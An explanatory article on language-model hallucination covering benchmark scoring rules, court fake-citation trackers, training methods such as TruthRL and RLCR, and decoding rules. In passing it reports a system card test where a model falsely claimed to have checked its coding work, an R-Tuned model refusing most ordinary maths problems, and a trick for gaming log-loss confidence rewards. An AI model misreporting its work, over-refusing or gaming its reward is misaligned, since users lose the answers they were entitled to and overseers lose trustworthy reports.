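Accuracy gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero, so training or choosing models for accuracy rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses an AI grader to score chat answers out of 10, but "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

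They show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The figures are percentages of the questions.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions included the rule that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and became the more accurate of the two. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than it had before and got about 6 more right, so declining most of those questions had been sensible.

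The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p)L

by answering. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 0 the model should always answer. With L = 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and for L = 3 and L = 9 the thresholds are 75% and 90%. AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to L = 1.

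If a model knows nothing about a person, its guess at their birthday has a probability p of 1/365 of being right, and guessing loses points on average once the penalty for an error exceeds 1/364 of a point. A model that is 97% sure of the capital of France should answer unless the penalty exceeds about 32 points.

Penalties like this are common in exams, where students know about them in advance. A penalty applied only during scoring can't affect how the model answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the prompt next to the question. The rule can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, the model should again answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version because they consider it easier to understand.

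Tests with open rubrics are less like ordinary use than tests without them, because people rarely attach a scoring rule to a question. The right penalty also varies with the question, since an error about how many people a lift can carry is worse than a wrong guess at an acronym. When no penalty is stated, a model that needs one to behave well may misjudge how serious an error would be.

Some benchmarks also report calibration error, which doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, because a well-calibrated model can still be wrong nearly every time. Conversely, Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

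### Two answers to 4,326 questions

To test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They compared each model's plain answers with its answers under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the user gets "I don't know". A model that gave 3 July and then 15 June for a birthday would abstain, but one that gave Sydney twice as the capital of Australia would still answer Sydney.

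In the table, each cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, rule unstated | Penalty 0, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule unstated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
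| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With no penalty and no stated rule, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the safeguard lowers it for all four models. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, even though for GPT-5 it removes about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions while losing 7 correct ones. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard raises every score.

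Explaining the scoring rule in the prompt raises GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the safeguard, because the model declines more of the questions it would have got wrong. This takes almost no extra computation, whereas the safeguard needs two answers and a comparison for every question.

With a penalty of 0 and the rule stated, the safeguard adds one or two points for each model. Abstaining has no benefit under that rule, so Kalai and colleagues changed the second step to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains therefore show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence about abstaining.

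They also tried penalties of 3 and 9. When the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, the penalty can't affect the answers, so we can calculate the scores for 3 and 9 from the ones above. Each point of penalty lowers the score by the share of wrong answers, which is the difference between the scores for penalties 0 and 1. The results are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals.

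| Model, rule unstated | Wrong per 100 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 → 9 | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44 → 14 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | 47 → 15 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 → 20 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

When the prompt did state these penalties, the models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, and the safeguard again improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models still scored below zero at both penalties, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to everything. At penalty 3, the rule implied that a model should answer only when more than 75% sure, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of its answers were right, so the models were clearly overconfident.

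Kalai and colleagues ran the models at their default settings and did not try to compare them fairly, so the table isn't a ranking. The models are also about a year old. Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that newer models can answer many more factual questions correctly, but the scoring argument still applies to them.

### False citations in court

Benchmarks don't measure how many false statements get past a model's users. Court filings provide some evidence, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cited decisions. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT, which contained more false citations. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers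 and their firm.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions from many countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It also includes a few cases in which a party alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it. It leaves out mere accusations of hallucination and doesn't attempt to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. The legal software company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 were from the United States, where court records are easier to search. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

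The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools are largely responsible. The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The database grew by 150 cases between mid-October and late November but had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions must be older decisions.

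A smaller British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, grew from 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Some of that growth may come from people looking harder for them.

Neither list gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. That number is almost certainly rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings use AI and courts find fewer false citations, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen, but more careful checking by lawyers would lower it even if the models hadn't improved.

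Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that those caught had most often used chatbots. Professionals make the same mistake. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search, so the prosecutor may not have meant to use a chatbot.

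### Who pays for an error

Invented sources can cost money outside the courts too. According to Voss, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review in October 2025 because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, described a similar embarrassment at KPMG in June 2026.

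In these cases the people who relied on the model suffered the consequences of its errors. But Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google shows above its search results. The court treated a summary as Google's own statement, so Google couldn't rely on the protection that search engines have when they display other people's pages. Other courts may not follow the ruling.

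Liability raises L in the scoring rule for Google. If a correct summary earns a fraction of a cent in advertising and a defamatory one costs thousands of euros, Google should show a summary about a named person only when it is extremely confident that the summary is correct, and otherwise show the ordinary search results. But Google pays for an error only if the person affected notices it and sues, so the effective penalty is much smaller than the damages in any one case.

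### How invented references can fade and still spread

In 2023 Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and searched for each cited work. They found that 55% of the citations were fake. In November 2026 Queen and Zou, of Stanford University, reported running the same prompts on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made up a citation, although some other models still did. Turner reads their results as showing that the best models make up citations at a rate of zero or close to it.

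The citation test was one of 50 that Queen and Zou repeated. They chose widely cited findings about language models, ran each study's set-up on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of that period. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
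|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | fake citations, miscounted letters |
| Weakened | 17 | invented software packages, hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 | (mostly preferences and judgements) |
| Strengthened | 3 | AI judges' preference for their own work |

For citations, a fifth of the original 55% rate would be 11%, so a finding can be "expired" while the fault remains. The fault may also still be strong in a few models. The prompts have been public for years, and developers may have trained against them or similar ones. Still, a fall from 55% to nearly nothing is too large to dismiss. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives about 16 months as the average lifespan of a finding. The median age of the models in published evaluations is almost exactly the same, so by the time a typical evaluation appears, the weakness it describes may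 be disappearing from new models.

Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated references. These were most common in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

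Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a similar study of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, reports that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. These papers average roughly 40 to 50 references each, so the later figure is only about one reference in 7,000 to 9,000. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000 would raise at least seven false alarms for every fake it caught. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem and that the team used several rounds of checks, including human reviewers.

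Timing explains part of the apparent conflict with the Stanford results. Yin's estimate is for 2025 and Topaz's figures stop in early 2026, but the newest models in Queen and Zou's study came out in September 2026. Papers can take a year or more to appear after drafting, and court decisions come months after the filings. If the newest models have nearly stopped inventing references, the literature wouldn't show it yet, though the falling number of court cases may be an early sign.

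Many people also use older or cheaper models, and far more people use AI than in 2023, so the number of fake references can rise even as models improve. For example, if authors draft 100,000 references with a model that invents 20% of them, they get 20,000 fakes. If they later draft 10 million with a model that invents 0.5%, they get 50,000, although the second model invents references 40 times less often. Even a model that invented one reference in 1,000 could account for every fake in the biomedical literature if it had written between a ninth and a seventh of all the references and nobody had checked them.

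A user who asks for a literature review also expects references and may check them. Topaz became interested in the problem after asking a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot added a reference that didn't exist. Topaz missed it while checking the citations, but a journal editor noticed it.

Counts of fake references also miss errors that involve real sources. Willison (2026) reproduced a correction from The New York Times, which had falsely attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. A program that checked only whether Poilievre and his speeches existed would have missed the error.

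## Training a model to know more and to admit ignorance

To stop a model from inventing birthdays, developers can train it on more dates, so that the right one gets most of the probability, or train it to write "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the date. The second method doesn't require any information about the person, but the model does need some internal signal of whether it has learned the date.

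### Putting more facts into the model

Repetition and size both help a model remember facts, though neither helps with a fact that no document mentions, such as an unpublished birthday. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of pretraining documents relevant to it. Larger models did better on facts with few documents, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer such questions well. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers about 79% of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, so developers have got many more obscure facts into models through some mixture of size and data.

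Pretraining a large model again to add a few missing facts is expensive. A cheaper option is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied how many of these examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than the ones that matched what it already knew, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions. A likely reason is that training a model to give confident answers it doesn't know also trains it to guess on other questions, for example by stating a date when it hasn't learned one.

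Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, saw a similar effect in a later model, although they didn't separate new facts from known ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and tested it without search on four sets of factual questions. On average, its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. About two thirds of that increase came from the model no longer declining any questions, when it had previously declined about 15%. The rest came from a fall in right answers, from 32.1% to 24.8%. They write in their summary that plain fine-tuning raises accuracy, but for this model it did so only in tests where the model also received search results.

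Learning more facts also doesn't help a model that misuses the ones it has. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home, although they have presumably learned that a car wash needs a car. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rates were 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

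Admitting ignorance can be easier for a model than learning the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

### How the reward changes the best choice

In reinforcement learning, the model samples answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is 2p − 1, as it would be on a benchmark with the same penalty. Without the penalty, it would be p.

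| Question | Chance of being right | Expected points if errors cost nothing | Expected points if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown birthday | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.99 |
| Doubtful fact | 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Fairly sure fact | 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Capital of France | 97% | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Abstaining always scores 0. When there is no penalty for errors, answering is better in every row, even for the birthday question. When each error loses 1 point, the best policy is to decline the first two questions and answer the others.

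Training works from sampled answers and their scores, so it has to find this policy by trial and error. Wei and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model samples 11 answers to each of two questions, and one of the 11 is "I don't know". Of the other ten, three are right for the first question and eight are right for the second.

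| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage, 30% question | Advantage, 80% question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | 1.55 | 0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.41 | −0.70 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.72 | −1.98 |

"I don't know" earns 0 points on both questions, but training makes it more likely for the first and less likely for the second. If the reward were −1 for everything except a right answer, an abstention would score the same as an error. Every response in a group of only errors and abstentions would then have an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from that group. When Wei and colleagues tried that reward, abstentions soon fell to almost none.

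Right answers gain the most in both columns because the reward also reveals the answers to the practice questions. Those answers don't help with other questions, where the model can apply only the general rule of abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. It can learn this rule only if its hidden states differ between questions it tends to get right and questions it tends to get wrong. The known-name features in Gemma and Claude are one such difference. If half of the questions are of the 30% kind and half of the 80% kind, a model that can tell them apart earns an average of 0.3 points per question by declining the 30% kind, while a model that can't does best to answer everything and earns 0.1.

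An error like "Sydney" for Australia's capital will probably remain after this training unless the question comes up in practice, because the model's hidden state when it makes the error resembles its hidden state when it recalls a fact it knows.

### Abstention by example and by reward

An earlier approach, R-Tuning, uses labelled examples instead of rewards. In the version Wei and colleagues tested, the model answers each practice question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, the researchers replace the correct answer with "I don't know", then fine-tune the model on the relabelled questions.

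This is a poor test of ignorance when a model can guess the right answer by chance. A model that guesses birthdays evenly has a 1 − (364/365)^256, or about 50%, chance of naming the right date at least once in 256 attempts. About half of the birthdays it knows nothing about would therefore keep their real dates as labels, which would train the model to guess.

TruthRL uses the rewards of +1, 0 and −1. The table gives percentages of questions for Llama 3.1 8B without search, averaged over the four question sets.

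| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 37% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model decline about the same share of questions. But after R-Tuning, the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before, so on average it did no better than declining questions at random. TruthRL removed more than half the errors and lost only about one right answer per 100 questions. R-Tuning worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, raising the share of its answers that were right from 27% to 46%, but that model then declined 79% of questions.

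Over-refusal was much worse on subjects outside the training. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding R-Tuning's labels to TruthRL, giving the model a point for abstaining on questions it had failed 256 times. This made the results slightly worse. They think this happened because the labels are fixed at the start, while the model's knowledge changes during training.

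TruthRL reduced the model's errors on CRAG from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% when the model received search results. The model seems to have become better at using the documents as well as at abstaining, whereas without search the gain came almost entirely from abstaining.

Changing the reward for "I don't know" changes how sure the model should be before it answers. If abstaining earns *a* points and an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, so it is better than abstaining when *p* exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained models with three values of *a* and tested them on CRAG with search.

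| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Between the last two rows, the model declines about 10 more questions per 100, with 6 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones. This roughly matches the theory, under which the model should be between 50% and 75% likely to be right on those extra questions. The step from the first row to the second fits less well, because the model should have been between 25% and 50% likely to be right on the extra questions it declined, but only about one in eight of its answers to them was right. The model trained with −0.5 was therefore still guessing too often.

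Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But they compare the three models with a score that also gives 0 for an abstention, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 49.2. A developer should therefore choose the reward according to how much harm an error would do.

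### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give its best answer together with a number for how sure it is, and leave the decision to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

c − (q − c)²

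where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expected reward in q is 2(p − q), so the reward peaks at p², when the stated confidence equals the true probability. On the 30% question, stating 30% earns 0.09 points on average, and stating 100% earns −0.4. On the 80% question, stating 80% earns 0.64 and stating 100% earns 0.6. Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

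TruthRL uses only the two extremes of this reward. An answer with a stated confidence of 100% earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0 either way, as "I don't know" does.

The squared penalty's upper limit of 1 is important. Another common penalty, the log loss, subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and it also rewards honest confidence. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can avoid the log loss by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. On the 30% question, an honest model can expect 0.3 − 0.61, or about −0.31 points. If the question is about a birthday, a model that answers "31 February" with 0% confidence gets 0, which is better. With the squared penalty, this trick also gets 0, but an honest model can expect 0.09.

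Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs containing those facts. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 is a gap of 37 percentage points.

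| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the six other tests, ordinary reinforcement learning left accuracy about the same but made calibration worse. The trained model's calibration error was almost exactly what it would get by always stating 100% confidence, which is 0.37 at 63% accuracy and about 0.46 at 53.9%. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 had already shown that post-training can damage calibration, and this experiment suggests how, since the reward does not depend on the confidence the model states.

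RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on the kind of question the model was trained on, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a reader shouldn't take "80%" literally there. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers gave a calibration error of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 points on the other tests, but it requires running two large models.

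RLCR also reduced the calibration error on mathematics problems, from 0.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.10. Damani and colleagues reduced the error further by first fine-tuning the model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. But the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell considerably, possibly because the fine-tuning made it forget some of what it had learned. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence.

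### Preference pairs for longer answers

A single score of right or wrong suits a question with one answer but not a biography, which makes many claims. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) had a model write several versions of the same text and ranked them by how factual their claims were. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked text in each pair. One ranking method checked the claims against reference texts, and the other needed no reference texts because it used the model's own confidence in the claims. The trained model's rate of factual errors was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

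Ranking texts by the model's own confidence favors texts that repeat a misconception over texts that correct it if the model is confident in the misconception. Checking against references avoids this problem where the references cover the claim, but few references give an obscure person's birthday.

Training on human preferences helps only if the rankings reward accuracy. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with RLHF, the usual method of reinforcement learning from human preferences. Without search, RLHF raised Llama's average error rate from 53.1% to 57.8% and lowered its share of correct answers from 32.1% to 20.7%. RLKF, a variant meant to teach models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, reduced the error rate to 34.7%, but the model also gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions.

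### From o3 to GPT-6

OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, stated more falsehoods about people than their predecessor, o1. On PersonQA, a test with questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, more than twice o1's rate, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. Nobody understood why, according to the article's headline.

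Training that rewards only correctness may be part of the explanation. Damani and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning models became less well calibrated and hallucinated more after such training. O4-mini's frequent guessing on SimpleQA also fits this explanation. But the evidence is circumstantial, since the same models could also have lost knowledge about people for other reasons.

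OpenAI's next generation of models did better. The company's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on real ChatGPT conversations where the models could search the web.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
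| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures work out to about 1.1 wrong claims per answer for o3 and 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking, while the number of correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. So gpt-5-thinking didn't become more accurate just by writing much less. o3's regression also looks less severe in this table, because with web search it had about the same share of incorrect claims as GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write out long reasoning first.

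Without search, much of the improvement came from abstaining, as in the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini with o4-mini.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The difference was largest when the models had very little time to reason.

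OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour Astra. If some of the reports were about Sol, the test contains many questions that Sol is known to get wrong, but none that users reported because of Astra's answers.

Two other tests in the same document measure more directly whether models admit ignorance. In one, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra to mention the missing tool in its final message. The other test used coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. Sol made misleading statements about its work, such as claiming to have checked something it hadn't, four times as often as Astra.

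The GPT-6 results are encouraging, but they don't show how often Astra abstains when it could have answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a low error rate on AA-Omniscience but left many questions without a full answer, including some that Claude Fable 5.2 got right.

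## Changing how the next token is chosen

Decoding methods leave a model's trained weights alone and either limit which tokens the program may draw or adjust their probabilities. They take little compute, and sampling seems like an obvious cause of false statements. If a model states a false date because the program happened to draw an unlikely token, a stricter rule for drawing should prevent the error.

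Changing how the next token is chosen can remove some errors. Greedy decoding, for example, removes the few draws in 100 that don't give "Paris", but only because the model already gives "Paris" the highest probability.

### Temperature and truncation

Suppose a question has four possible answers, each a single token. The model assigns a probability of 45% to one wrong answer, 35% to the right answer, and 10% to each of two other wrong answers. Greedy decoding always returns the 45% answer, and a low temperature makes that answer more likely.

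Truncation rules instead drop the least likely tokens, scale up the probabilities of the rest so they sum to 1, and draw from those. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few tokens when those few hold most of the probability and many when the probability is spread out. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

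| Rule | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 59% | 36% | 6% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 56% | 44% | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.7 | 56% | 44% | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p with a fraction of 0.5 | 56% | 44% | 0 |

Mild truncation helps here because it removes only wrong answers, while strict truncation also removes the right one. None of these rules changes how the tokens rank by probability, so no setting can raise the right answer's probability above 50%.

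The example makes greedy decoding look worse than it is, because it assumes that the model's first choice is wrong. If the model is calibrated, then across many questions with these probabilities, greedy decoding would be right 45% of the time, because it always picks the top answer. Plain sampling would be right on 0.45² + 0.35² + 2 × 0.1², or about 35%, of them. A calibrated model that gets one attempt therefore does best with greedy decoding, but when its first choice is wrong, it will give the same wrong answer every time the question is asked.

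When a model hasn't learned someone's birthday, the decoding rule changes how much its answers vary but not how often they are right. Greedy decoding may even be more misleading, since someone who asks twice gets the same date. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of hallucination in industrial use, likewise accepts that a low temperature reduces variation between runs but doesn't count this as a remedy, because a low temperature can't prevent errors that come from missing or outdated associations in the model.

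Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer when that answer takes several tokens. Suppose a model gives "July" a probability of 40%, spread evenly over its 31 days, and "May" 35%, all of it on 12 May. Greedy decoding writes "July" and ends up with a date that had a probability of about 1.3%, instead of 12 May.

### Less randomness as a sentence goes on

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) suggested that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. In the paper's example, a model wrote the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Nothing is false up to "is", and the sentence could have opened in many other ways, but few endings would have made it true.

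Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p with a threshold that shrinks. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where λ sets how fast the threshold falls and ω is a floor. The threshold returns to p at each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth.

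Lee and colleagues used a pretrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to continue sentences about topics covered in Wikipedia. They counted a name, date or similar item as an error if it didn't appear in the topic's article, which is a harsh test because an article omits many true facts.

| Rule | Names and dates in error | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
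| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

Greedy decoding made the fewest errors but often repeated itself. After a sentence about lung cancer, a much larger model with 530 billion parameters repeatedly wrote the same estimate from the American Cancer Society. Factual-nucleus sampling avoided most of the errors that top-p added and much of greedy decoding's repetition. It also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p with a lower threshold at the same level of diversity. Diversity here is the share of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of a prompt, so greedy decoding, which writes the same continuation ten times, can't score above 0.1.

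The rule is less effective when facts come early in a sentence. In "On 3 July 1980, he was born in Leeds", the date appears while the threshold is still high. *REAL Sampling* (2024) describes a later method that adjusts the threshold by predicting how much randomness is acceptable at each position, regardless of how far into the sentence it is.

Even with greedy decoding, the smaller model got about 40% of names and dates wrong by this measure. The larger model made fewer errors even with ordinary top-p, a looser rule, getting 33% wrong. With greedy decoding, it got 21% wrong.

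### Temperature tests on newer models

Lee and colleagues tested models that had only been pretrained, and most recent tests of chat models have found a smaller effect of temperature. An apparent exception is *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), which found that accuracy fell in every model as the temperature rose. Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, which excluded any where randomness might have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

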